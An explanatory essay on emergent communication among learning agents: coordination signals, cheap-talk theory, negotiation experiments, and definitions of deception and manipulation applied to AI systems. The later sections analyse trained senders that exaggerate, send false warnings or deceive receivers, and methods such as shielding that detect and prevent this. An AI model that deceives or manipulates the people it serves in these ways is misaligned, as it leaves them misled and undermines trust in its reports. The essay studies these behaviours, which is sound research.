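The evidence from a larger game is weaker. In a predator–prey task with two agents on each side, Chen and colleagues ran 10,000 games from one starting position. Predators with the signal caught the prey 3,806 times, 24% more than the 3,068 catches by predators trained with the same algorithm but without the signal. Across random starting positions, the scores were 3.32 ± 0.47 with the signal and 3.07 ± 0.65 without it. That difference of 0.25, or 8%, is smaller than either margin. Predators that had the signal but not the extra training term scored 3.14. With a second learning algorithm, the signal sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

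Cacciamani and colleagues found that this method also fell short in their own game, as did two established algorithms without a signal. They used a harder version in which matching on the left paid 100 and matching on the right paid 50. If the team goes left with probability x, it earns 100x against an opponent on the left and 50(1 − x) against one on the right. It does best when these are equal, at x = 1/3, and then earns 33.3. A fair coin would guarantee only 25, and independent choices at most 17.2. (These values follow from the rules; the paper shows its results as curves.)

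Their own method learned how often each signal should occur as well as what to do after it. It also took its training examples from games in which teammates could see each other's actions, then trained the agents to reproduce that behaviour from the signal alone. The resulting teams came close to the best possible reward. In another game, two guards had to be at the same one of four sites when an opponent attacked it. The guards learned to match each signal to a site and both go there, though the signals had no prior link to the sites.

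In both studies the experimenters supplied the signal, so no agent had to learn to send it. An agent's own random message could serve the same purpose if teammates saw it and opponents didn't. But learning to send one would face the problem that stalled RIAL in the two-bit game, because a random message brings no reward until teammates coordinate their responses to it.

### Announcing a plan

An agent can say what it is going to do and let the others adapt, instead of tossing a coin. Brennen Hill and colleagues designed a channel for such messages in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*. Two agents on a grid must stand on two goals, one agent on each. They share a reward of 1 for success, lose 0.1 if both stand on the same goal, and lose 0.01 per step. Each agent's message goes through four stages.

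1. The agent's network combines its recent observations with the last message from its teammate into an internal state.
2. The network samples an action from the agent's own policy and predicts the internal state that would follow. It does this three times, producing a short imagined future.
3. An attention mechanism, which weights some parts of its input more than others, summarises the three predicted states.
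4. The network turns the summary into eight symbols, each from a set of eight, and sends them.

Hill and colleagues compared this with an ordinary learned channel and with no channel. The agents could see only two cells away and had 200 steps.

| Channel | Success, 10 × 10 grid | Success, 15 × 15 grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Learned, one bit per step | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| Intention messages | 99.9% | 96.5% |

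Chauhan and Bera object that the two channels had very different capacities, so the learned one may have been too narrow. They describe the intention message as a continuous vector of unknown size. But the current version of the paper specifies eight symbols, which come to 8 × log₂ 8 = 24 bits per step, compared with one for the learned channel.

An appendix to *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* partly answers the objection. When Hill and colleagues gave the learned channel more symbols or more messages per step, it did worse. Only single messages with two or three possible values reliably got above 1% success. Capacity alone therefore can't explain the gap, although none of these channels had the same format as the intention messages or the extra network layers that produced them. In Chauhan and Bera's comparison, a scripted sender easily beat a learned one with two bits each, so a gap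 can exist without a difference in capacity. But their scripted sender named a hidden fact, so the result doesn't show that sending plans works better than sending observations.

It is also unclear whether the intention messages announced plans. Hill and colleagues trained the whole network on reward, and the training they describe has no term that penalises inaccurate imagined futures. The imagined states also start from the agent's observations, so a message could just as well describe a goal the sender has found. That would be very useful to a teammate on a 15 × 15 grid where agents see two cells away. An experimenter could test this by feeding the same message network the current internal state instead of the imagined ones and seeing whether success fell.

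The task didn't require messages, although the agents without a channel failed to learn it and scored 0%. On the 10 × 10 grid, an agent following a fixed loop through all 100 cells would visit every one within 99 moves. Two such agents could each stop at the first goal they reached. If both stopped at the same goal, one of them would always move on, and they would still finish within the 200 steps.

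In one of the experiments with the one-bit channel, both agents could see the whole 6 × 6 grid, so they had nothing to tell each other except which goal each would take. Hill and colleagues shuffled the order in which one agent saw the goals, so that the pair couldn't use that order to divide them. After training, the agents succeeded 89.4% of the time, and 88.6% when the experimenters fixed every message at 0. The average number of steps rose from 4.39 to 4.43. Hill and colleagues take this as confirmation that the agents were using the messages, but the difference in success rate is less than one percentage point, and they give no margin of error. The agents had evidently learned to divide the goals mostly without the channel, as in Battle of the Sexes.

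### The secret handshake

In the games so far, agents that learn a fixed habit can do well, provided nobody is trying to exploit it, but in the *stag hunt* they can get stuck in a bad one. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other does. A stag is worth 4 to each if both hunt it, but a lone stag hunter gets 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to hunt it too. Two agents that start by choosing at random would average 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so training would push both towards hare.

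A signal before the hunt can help, even if it costs nothing to send. Imagine a large population that hunts hare and never uses a certain signal. A few newcomers send that signal, hunt stag with anyone who also sends it, and hunt hare with everyone else. If they make up a share x of the population and hunters meet at random, a newcomer averages

4x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + x,

while the others still get 3. If more successful strategies become more common, the newcomers take over. Arthur Robson called this a "secret handshake" in 1990, because it lets cooperators recognise each other.

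Skyrms (2002), in *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, studied signals of this kind in evolving populations that play the stag hunt. He was responding to the view that free signals don't matter unless the players' interests coincide completely. The information in the handshake is transient. The signal shows which type a hunter belongs to while both types are common, but not once everyone sends it. Speaker consistency and CIC would both be zero if measured only in the final population, although a hunter who failed to send the signal would find its partner hunting hare.

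The handshake works only if the existing population doesn't already use the signal. It must also survive impostors, who give the signal and then don't cooperate. In the stag hunt, an impostor gets 3 from a hare when it could have had 4 from a stag, so impostors don't spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Lowe and colleagues used, two cooperators earn 3 each, but an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 4. Impostors would therefore do better than the cooperators they deceive, and the handshake would stop working.

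The outcome also depends on who meets whom. Zollman, in *Talking to Neighbors*, added spatial structure to a stag hunt with signals and found results strikingly different from those of earlier models. This calls for caution in applying the handshake to reinforcement learning, because newcomers gain only when they meet other newcomers. When two agents learn separately, the first to try the handshake has no partner who knows it. Agents that share network weights learn the handshake together, so they should find it more easily.

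### Is an announced plan just another report?

If A's 0 means that A is about to go through the door, one could object that the message is still a report, about A instead of the floor.

Sometimes the difference between an intention message and a report is only a matter of wording. Suppose A checks its battery to decide whether to go first, then sends B the symbol that matches its decision. Changing the battery level would change the symbol, while changing only the symbol would affect B's behavior but not A's. We would expect the same results whether we called the message an intention message or a report about A.

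The distinction matters when the symbol helps determine the plan. Suppose A picks a symbol at random and both robots then follow it. A has no plan to report yet when it sends the symbol. We can tell this case from the others by switching the symbol and showing the new one to both robots. If they were using it as a coin flip, they will go through in the opposite order and lose nothing. If A had already decided to go first, both robots will enter the doorway and jam. If the symbol was a report about a crate, B will run into the crate or take a detour for no reason.

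This test works only if the sender can respond to its own message. The agents in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* could, because each one saw all the messages before acting. In Hill and colleagues' design, the network computes the action and the message separately from the same internal state, and only the teammate receives the message. The sender's action can't depend on the message it is sending, so the message can at most predict what the sender will do. Calling it an "intention message" or a "report about the sender" therefore leads to the same predictions for that system.

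Unlike a report about a crate, an announcement can also become true because the receiver believes it. If player 2 believes that player 1 is going to the opera, player 2 will go there, and the opera becomes player 1's best choice even if player 1 had no plan before. The same holds for announcing "stag" in the game above. But if a hare were worth 3.5 when the other hunter went after the stag, perhaps because there was less competition for hares, a hunter who planned to take a hare would also gain by announcing "stag". Hunting stag together would still be best for both, at 4 each, but the other hunter would no longer have a reason to believe the announcement alone.

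## What do agents say when their interests conflict?

If a hunter gains by announcing "stag" no matter what it plans to do, the other hunter learns nothing from the announcement. Most conflicts of interest are only partial. If two agents want almost the same thing, the receiver can learn something from the sender even when it knows that the sender would like to mislead it.

### How much a biased sender can say

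Suppose robot A can see how long the floor beyond the door will stay blocked, and B has to decide how long to wait. B wants to wait exactly that long, but A wants B to wait a little longer so that A can have the door to itself. Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled this kind of situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* and worked out how much an expert will tell someone with slightly different interests.

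The state θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and B chooses an action a. B loses (a − θ)² and A loses (a − θ − b)², where b is A's *bias*. Sending a message doesn't change either agent's loss. A can't credibly report θ exactly, because if B believed every report, A would do better to report θ + b. But A may still be able to tell B roughly where θ lies, for example by sending "short" when θ is below some cutoff c and "long" when it is above.

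1. B knows only which interval θ is in, so its best action is the middle of that interval. This is c/2 after "short" and (1 + c)/2 after "long".
2. When θ is exactly c, A must be indifferent between the messages. Otherwise it would also prefer the same message on the other side of the cut, and the code would break down.
3. A's ideal action at the cut is c + b. For A to be indifferent, this must lie halfway between B's two responses, so c + b = ½[c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = ¼ + c/2.
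4. Solving for c gives c = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and B waits 0.15 after "short" and 0.65 after "long". At the cut, A would like B to wait 0.4, which is equally far from both. As b grows, the cut moves down until it reaches 0 at b = ¼. When b is ¼ or more, A would always say "long", so its message can't convey anything.

A smaller bias leaves room for more messages. An equilibrium with N messages exists only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1, which allows two messages at b = 0.1 and three at b = 0.05. The three intervals then have lengths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15. They widen towards the top because A wants to exaggerate upwards, and vague messages at the top make exaggerating less attractive. Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibrium messages take this form of intervals under fairly general assumptions. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria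 exist and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

Both robots gain from the messages that remain. At b = 0.1, B's average loss is 0.083 without messages and 0.031 with two. A's loss is 0.01 higher than B's in each case, so A gains just as much. If A could commit to reporting θ exactly, its loss would fall to 0.01. Without that commitment, A's temptation to exaggerate raises its own loss, because B knows about it.

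### Babbling, and a way out of it

Babbling is also an equilibrium at any level of bias, with B always waiting ½. Montes-Gonzalez suggests that a similar deadlock may explain why some of the evolved robots never used their signal.

Conflicting interests can push learning agents towards babbling. A receiver that loses reward by trusting exaggerated messages learns to give them less weight. Once it ignores them entirely, the sender gains nothing by keeping its messages informative. The messages can then stop reflecting what the sender sees, which gives the receiver even less reason to start listening again.

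*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) shows that learners can escape babbling when their interests coincide. The sender is a Q-learner, which estimates the reward for each message in each state and usually sends the message with the highest estimate. The receiver knows the sender's current rule and always responds optimally to it. If one message becomes slightly more common in state x by chance, the receiver's response to it moves slightly towards x. The sender then earns more from that message in state x and less in distant states, so it learns to use the message mainly around x. This makes the message more informative, and the process repeats.

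In 1,000 simulated runs with 21 states and no bias, all starting from babbling, the agents ended with 98.0% to 99.5% of the benefit of perfect information. The sender in the two-bit game didn't have the help of a receiver that responded immediately to accidental patterns, because its receiver was still learning.

### Learners in Crawford and Sobel's game

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) tested the theory with two agents that learned from reward. They used six states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and 11 possible actions. They tried 101 levels of bias, with 1,000 runs at each level, and reduced the agents' random exploration as training went on.

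The coarse grid changes the predictions slightly. If A's bias b is below 0.1, A has no reason to exaggerate, because moving B up a whole step of 0.2 would leave B's action further from A's ideal. Some information can survive up to b = 0.3, rather than ¼. The last informative code to disappear as b grows uses one message for state 0 and another for all other states, and B answers them with 0 and 0.6. In state 0, A's ideal action is b, so A stays honest as long as b is below 0.3.

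The learners behaved much as the theory predicts. Nearly all runs ended at an equilibrium, and messages became less informative as the bias grew. At intermediate levels of bias, messages carried as much information as in the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one. The agents reached the second most informative equilibrium when the sender had little to gain from the most informative one.

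Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, found that no equilibrium was stable under learning when they gave their sender a bias. In simulations, the sender used one message for all states above a threshold. Below the threshold it kept changing its code, though at any moment the code revealed the state almost exactly. In each state the sender learned to use the message for the next state up, the receiver adjusted to the new meaning, and the sender exaggerated again. Both agents earned more than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game.

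The two studies differ in the receiver's speed of learning, the number of states, and whether exploration eventually stops, so it isn't clear which explains their different results. Learning speed probably matters most for the receiver. In Calvano and colleagues' model, the receiver always knows the current code, so exaggeration can't mislead it for long. A slower receiver would keep acting on old meanings, which would benefit the sender and hurt the receiver until it caught up.

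### Turning up the conflict

Most early results with neural networks were negative, and Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, suspected that researchers had tested conflicts that were too severe. They moved the sender–receiver game onto a circle, where the two agents' preferred positions were a fixed angle apart, from 0° (identical interests) to 180° (fully opposed interests). Each agent's loss was the distance between its preferred position and the position the receiver chose, which averages 90° if the receiver has no information.

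Agents trained with standard learning algorithms learned to communicate when their interests conflicted only in part. They communicated less as the angle between their targets grew, and very little from 120° onwards. Noukhovitch and colleagues counted messages as communication only if both agents did better with them than without, since a gain for one agent alone could come from exploiting the other.

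Payoffs calculated from the rules of the game help to explain the decline. If the receiver learned everything, it would go to its own preferred position and the sender would lose the full angle between them. The sender would prefer this to silence only if the angle were below 90°. At 120°, each agent would lose only 60° by meeting halfway, but nothing would hold the receiver to that once it knew its own target. Condorelli and Furlan point out that nobody has worked out the equilibria of the game on a circle, so it is unknown how close the agents came to the theoretical limit.

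### Bargaining over fruit and vegetables

The best-known negative result comes from *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018). Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has its own private value, from 0 to 10, for each type of item. They take turns proposing a division, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. The limit varies at random between 4 and 10 turns, because with a fixed limit one agent learned to wait for the last turn and make a lopsided offer.

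Cao and colleagues compared two channels. On the *proposal channel*, each agent sees the division the other proposes, which takes effect if the agent seeing it accepts. On the *linguistic channel*, agents exchange strings of arbitrary symbols. When only the linguistic channel is open, agents still make proposals that determine the rewards, but the agent that accepts a proposal can't see it. *Self-interested* agents were trained on their own rewards, and *prosocial* agents on the sum of both agents' rewards. The table shows the average joint reward as a share of the highest possible.

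| Agents | No channel | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Symbols didn't help the self-interested agents, which mostly repeated one symbol and proposed to keep everything. When they could see each other's proposals, they compromised and got roughly equal shares. Prosocial agents did best with symbols alone. They did slightly worse when they could also see proposals, which Cao and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training.

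To find out what the messages conveyed, Cao and colleagues trained classifiers to recover each agent's private values from them. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For prosocial pairs, the classifiers recovered agent B's values with 81% accuracy but agent A's with only 26%. B was evidently telling A what it wanted, and A was choosing the division. Since A had to compare B's values with its own, B's messages look more like reports than commands. For self-interested pairs, the figures were 25% and 21%.

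A self-interested B has reason to keep quiet, because if A knew B's values, it could offer B the least that B would accept. But the design also makes lying unusually easy, because an agent can send any symbols it likes and then propose to keep everything, and the other agent can't see the proposal. Cao and colleagues cite Crawford and Sobel's result that communication stops once interests diverge by enough. In the waiting game that point is b = ¼, but the negotiation game has no single measure of bias, so we can't say whether theory predicts silence there. Cao and colleagues' own finding may also be fragile, since Noukhovitch and colleagues couldn't reproduce it for the linguistic channel.

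Agents can do much better when they already share a language and don't have to invent one with a rival. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language models drew on a limited supply. When their interests competed, they achieved 18.0% of the possible joint benefit without talking and 63.2% with several turns of non-binding talk. Much of this gain seems to come from coordination, since their requests stayed within the supply in 21.8% of rounds without talk and 69.5% with it.

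### Messages in a social dilemma

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a receiver has no reason to believe a promise to cooperate, because the sender earns more by defecting. Lazaridou and Baroni report that simple cheap talk also failed among self-interested agents in larger, multi-step dilemmas of this kind.

*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of message in a repeated version of the game. The agents were Q-learners built from simulated quantum circuits instead of ordinary neural networks. They played 2,000 games of 50 rounds each and saw both players' previous moves. Agents that used RIAL to send each other two bits per round mostly defected and earned only slightly more than agents with no channel.

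Another scheme, MATE, did much better. An agent whose situation is not getting worse sends its partner a token that adds 1 to the partner's reward. The partner sends back a token worth +1 if it is also doing well, and −1 if it isn't. With the best version, both agents cooperated in over 87% of rounds. But these tokens change the payoffs and follow a rule the designers wrote, so they are closer to rewards and penalties than to learned messages.

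Learned binary messages had partial success in the repeated stag hunt, where a hunter has no reason to abandon a partner who is going to cooperate. This fits the pattern that messages work better when interests overlap more. But the evidence is weak because the quantum agents were weak learners. In a larger apple-harvesting game, they all did worse than an ordinary neural network, and many did worse than random play for much of their training.

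### Loss of information is not deceit

These experiments show that messages tend to carry less information when interests conflict, but the remaining messages need not be manipulative. In Crawford and Sobel's two-message equilibrium, each message is a vague report. B's response to each message is correct on average, and B does better than it would by ignoring A. A would like to mislead B but can't, because B knows the rule that A follows.

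A message that leaves out information doesn't prove that the agents' interests conflict, either. Calvano and colleagues' sender never learned to reveal every state, even when it had no bias and started from an honest code. It sometimes sent random messages to explore. Because any message might be random, the receiver moved its action slightly towards the middle. The sender then learned to exaggerate to offset this shift, which benefited both agents, and several states near the ends of the range came to share a message.

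To show that messages carry less information because the agents' interests conflict, an experimenter therefore has to change only the rewards and keep the task and learning algorithm the same, as Cao et al. and Noukhovitch et al. did. Showing manipulation also requires comparing how well the receiver does with the messages to how well it would do without them.

### What keeps a message honest

**Penalties** can make messages credible if they are larger for lying than for telling the truth. A fixed penalty per symbol doesn't do this, because it applies equally to lies and true messages. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds messages that carry a penalty for misreporting to Crawford and Sobel's model. In a simple version, suppose A reports r and loses k(r − θ)², where θ is the truth. If A always inflates its report by d and B always subtracts d, A has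 no reason to change its report when d = b/k. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, A adds 0.1 every time and B subtracts it, so B learns θ exactly even though every report is false. This works only while A has room to inflate its report. If reports can't go above 1, states near the top have to share messages.

**Verification** lets a sender prove what it says. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik describes a line of research, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which senders can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose A can send B a photograph of the blocked floor that shows how long it will take to clear. If A sends nothing, B assumes the average wait among the cases where A stays silent. A therefore gains by sending the photograph whenever the true wait is longer than that average. This lowers the average for the remaining cases, so A gains by sending it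 in more of them, until silence can only mean that the wait is zero. A's bias no longer matters, because B can work out the truth whether or not A sends the photograph. The visible proposals in the negotiation game helped for a related reason, since an agent could see exactly what it would get by accepting.

**Repetition** gives a sender something to lose by lying. Suppose mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 3 per round, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 4. Two players promise to cooperate, and each will defect forever if the other breaks the promise. Keeping the promise is worth 3/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and breaking it is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), so keeping it is at least as good when γ is ⅓ or more. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) found that people who could communicate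 cooperated more in a repeated game, although they remained unsure of each other. Cao and colleagues suspected that their self-interested agents might have learned to use cheap talk if they had remembered earlier games. But Kölle and colleagues' agents mostly defected even though they had a discount factor of 0.9 and could see the previous round. Repetition makes honesty worthwhile only if the other player punishes lies, and learners have to discover that too.

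**Reputation** extends this to receivers that the sender hasn't met before. If every robot in a warehouse can read a shared log of A's false warnings, A risks its credibility with all of them when it deceives B. This requires receivers to know who sent a message. Cao and colleagues came close to testing reputation by training one agent with a community of ten, with and without name tags that identified the community's members to it. In one setting, where agents exchanged proposals and only one of the ten was prosocial, a self-interested agent that moved first earned 0.81 from the prosocial agent without name tags and 0.96 with them. The tags helped it recognise the partner it could exploit, but the community had no record of how it had treated others, so it had no reputation to protect.

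## When does a message count as manipulation?

Robot A sometimes falsely warns B that the floor is blocked. Each false warning looks like manipulation, but B still does better by heeding A's messages than by ignoring them. So the answer depends on whether we judge the single false message or A's whole policy, and on what we compare B's results with. Biologists, philosophers and economists have made these choices differently.

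### Managing the receiver

In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that natural selection favours a signal because of what it makes the receiver do for the signaller. Early students of animal behaviour had mostly assumed that signals carried reliable information. Dawkins and Krebs rejected this assumption and suggested abandoning the idea of information transfer altogether.

Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, explained how predicting others' behaviour leaves an animal open to manipulation. Animals benefit from these predictions, so they come to respond to small signs of what another will do next, such as bared teeth before a bite. Krebs and Dawkins call this mind-reading. Once rivals retreat from bared teeth, a dog can drive them away by baring its teeth even when it isn't ready to fight. Mind-reading gives the manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous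 system". Where interests conflict, they predicted an arms race between manipulative signallers and sceptical receivers, with signals taking ever more effort to produce. Where interests coincide, they expected signals that take little effort, which Noble, in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, calls "conspiratorial whispers", using their phrase.

Critics answer that receivers evolve too. If responding to a call harms receivers, those that ignore it have more offspring, and eventually none respond. A signal can therefore last only if responding to it benefits receivers on average, usually because the signal carries information they can use.

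The dispute resumed in 2010, when Owren, Rendall and Ryan, in *Redefining animal signaling*, proposed defining signals by their central function of influencing receivers rather than transmitting encoded information. As Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe this approach, signallers whose interests diverge from the receiver's use signals whose physical properties make them hard to ignore. Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues (2010), in *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication*, replied with evidence from food calls, alarm calls and the calls of different individuals. Animals' responses to these calls suggest that they get information from signals and that this information affects what they do.

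A rattlesnake's rattle, an example in *A primer on animal communication* (2013), seems to fit both the view that signals influence and the view that they inform. Warm snakes are more dangerous to squirrels than cold ones, and their rattles are louder and click faster. Squirrels respond differently to the two. The snake presumably gains by making the squirrel back off. But a cold snake gains nothing by revealing that it is cold, so the squirrel also picks up information that the rattle didn't evolve to provide.

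Both sides are partly right about learned messages. Training keeps a sender sending because its messages influence the receiver, and a receiver that can learn keeps responding because the messages carry information. But influence alone doesn't make a message manipulative, since honest reports also influence their receivers. In Treasure Hunt, for example, the finder's messages changed where the collector went, and the collector benefited.

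### Deception defined by behaviour

Philosophers commonly define deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not share. This definition is hard to apply to a neural network unless intention and belief are defined in a way we can check. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses definitions that Francis Rhys Ward developed with other colleagues. These refer only to what agents do in a causal model, a graph showing which variables, including the agents' decisions and payoffs, affect which others.

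- An agent *believes* something if it acts as it would after observing that it was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false.
- An agent *intends* an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent would then be willing to switch.
- S *deceives* T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it.

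Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game between S and T. S is strong nine times in ten, and only S knows whether it is. S defends or retreats, and T sees which before deciding whether to attack. T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone. S earns 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats.

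A weak S that defends meets every condition. T does not attack, just as it would not if it had observed that S was strong, but it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat, because it would earn 3 instead of 2, so it defends to prevent the attack.

But S defends every time, so its move carries no information. T is right in 90% of games, just as it would be if it couldn't see S at all. In the other 10%, its false belief is only its initial guess. This differs from babbling because T would respond if S retreated, though S never does. The definition covers S's policy because it compares that policy with an honest one, under which T would be right every time.

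In their other game, T bets on a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. S knows the number and sends T a signal. S normally gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten it gains more if T bets on the next number up. S's best policy is to report truthfully nine times in ten and mislead T otherwise. T's best policy is to believe every report, because it is then right 90% of the time, compared with a third of the time if it guesses. Each false report is deceptive, but the policy as a whole is very good for T. Robot A's occasional false warnings have the same structure.

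Sahbane and colleagues also compared two ways to train a sender not to deceive. One removes the effect of S's move on T during training, so that S can't learn to influence T. This produced an honest sender in the war game, but in the betting game S learned nothing, because influencing T was its only way to earn anything. The other method, *shielding*, checks candidate policies against the definition in every possible situation and rejects those that deceive. It produced the best honest policy in both games. The comparison shows that blocking all influence can also keep a sender from learning a useful honest policy, though shielding's exhaustive checks are feasible only in very small games, and T's policy was fixed throughout.

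### Definitions without intention

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes four things people may mean when they call an AI system manipulative: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training, so we can establish the incentive without knowing anything about the system's reasoning. A definition that combines incentive with harm doesn't require intent and applies to a network of any size.

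Incentive alone would be much too broad a test for manipulation. A system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward tends to depend on what they do. According to the paper, a system may also never act on an incentive it has. Considering a message's function addresses this problem, because the function depends on an effect the message actually had.

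*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues for including intent in the definition of manipulation, to separate systematic manipulation from accidental harm. Intent here requires only that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, not that it plans like a human. For messages between trained agents, we can draw the same distinction by function, meaning the effect that training selected the message for. If a sender exploring at random happens to send a message that leads a receiver into a crate, training has not selected the message for that effect, so the harm is accidental.

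Some studies define deception without requiring intent or harm. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), on language models playing a social deduction game, treats deception as an action that shifts other agents' beliefs and votes, though a truthful accusation would also shift them.

According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, the most influential account of manipulation defines it as hidden influence. The paper treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. A well-known example from economics shows how much a sender can gain without hiding anything.

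### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just decision and 0 for an unjust one. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must then report the result in full.

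Suppose the investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a share x of the innocent ones. Out of all defendants, 0.3 are then guilty with that result and 0.7x are innocent with it. The judge is willing to convict as long as guilt is at least as likely as innocence, which means

0.3 ≥ 0.7x, or x ≤ 3/7.

The prosecutor gets 0.3 + 0.7x convictions and therefore chooses x = 3/7. At that point, the judge is exactly indifferent after a "guilty" result, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. (With x slightly lower, she would strictly prefer to convict.)

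| Investigation | Defendants convicted | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Reveals everything | 30% | 100% |
| Prosecutor's choice | 60% | 70% |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. This isn't a mistake, because an "innocent" result proves innocence and a "guilty" result raises the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, where convicting is as likely to be right as acquitting. On average, the result removes 0.28 of her initial 0.88 bits of uncertainty about guilt. But she is right no more often than she would be without the investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits.

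The investigation changes the kind of error, however. Without it, the judge wrongly acquits 30% of defendants, and with it she wrongly convicts 30% instead. Both errors lower her payoff equally, but the defendants wouldn't consider them equally bad. The message harms defendants even though it is sent only to the judge.

The example depends on the prosecutor committing in advance to a rule for reporting results. A prosecutor who could report any result would always report "guilty", and the judge would stop listening, as in a babbling equilibrium. The commitment makes the report credible even though the prosecutor's and judge's interests conflict.

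Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. The prosecutor has an incentive and acts on it, but nothing is covert, and the judge does no worse than she would without him. Ward's behavioural definition of belief also fits this case poorly. After a "guilty" result, the judge thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely, but the definition counts her as believing that the defendant is guilty because she acts as she would after observing guilt.

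### The option of ignoring the message

The judge could not have lost on average, whatever investigation the prosecutor chose. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, σ(m | s) the sender's rule for choosing messages, and u(s, a) the receiver's payoff. A receiver that knows σ and responds optimally to each message earns

Σₘ maxₐ Σₛ p(s) σ(m | s) u(s, a).

One that ignores messages has to choose a single action and earns at most

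maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(s, a).

Reading the messages can't be worse, because a receiver that chooses its best action after each message could always choose the same one.

This limits how often A can give false warnings. Suppose the doorway is blocked on one trip in ten, and B loses ten minutes by driving into the blockage or two by taking a detour. Without messages, B does best to drive ahead, and loses one minute per trip on average. If A warned B only when the doorway was blocked, B would lose 0.2 minutes per trip. Suppose A also warns B on a share x of the trips when the doorway is clear. If B heeds every warning, it loses 2(0.1 + 0.9x) minutes per trip, which is no more than one minute as long as x ≤ 4/9. A can therefore send B on a detour on half of all trips, with four in five warnings false, before B would do better to ignore the warnings.

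B can do worse in the long run than it would without messages only if one of the assumptions fails. If B's policy is fixed, A can warn it on every trip and B will lose two minutes each time. A slow learner loses in the same way until it catches up, unlike the receiver that Calvano and colleagues modelled, which always knew the sender's current code.

B may also be mistaken about its partner. If one robot in twenty always warns, the rest are honest, and B can't tell them apart, B does best to heed warnings. It gains on average but loses whenever it meets the dishonest robot.

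The remaining possibility is that someone else reacts to the message. Suppose B wants to sell a battery to robot C, and neither knows whether it is good. A good battery is worth 3 to B and 4 to C, and a bad one is worth nothing to either. If both are equally likely, the battery is worth 1.5 to B and 2 to C on average, so they can trade at 1.75. Then A, which also sells batteries, sends B a truthful test result, and C knows that B has it. C would pay at most 2 without knowing the result, and B won't sell a good battery for that. C therefore expects any battery B offers to be bad and refuses to buy. B keeps a battery worth 1.5 on average instead of receiving 1.75, a loss of 0.25. Ignoring the result wouldn't help B unless C could see that B was ignoring it. The message harmed B without giving anyone a false belief, so a definition of manipulation that requires deception would miss it.

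The same reasoning helps with a question that Planer and Godfrey-Smith leave open. They say informative signalling appears impossible when one agent's gain always equals the other's loss, but they know of no proof. In equilibrium, the receiver does at least as well as it would by ignoring the messages, and the sender can keep it from doing any better by always sending the same message. So neither agent can gain from the messages on average, though this doesn't quite prove that the messages carry no information.

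Opposed preferences can be less extreme than that. Planer and Godfrey-Smith also describe a computer search through hundreds of thousands of games with three states. In a few of them, informative signals survived in equilibrium even though sender and receiver ranked the acts in opposite orders in every state. Rankings leave out the size of the payoffs, so both sides can still gain on average.

### Compared with what?

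The examples come out differently depending on whether we compare the receiver's results with silence or with honest messages.

| Receiver | Right with no messages | Right with the sender's policy | Right with honest messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| T in the war game | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| T in the betting game | 33% | 90% | 100% |
| The judge | 70% | 70% | 100% |

All of these receivers do at least as well with their sender as they would with none, but they would do better with an honest one. In everyday life, people often judge manipulation by comparing it with honesty, since we expect others not to mislead us even when we are better off for knowing them.

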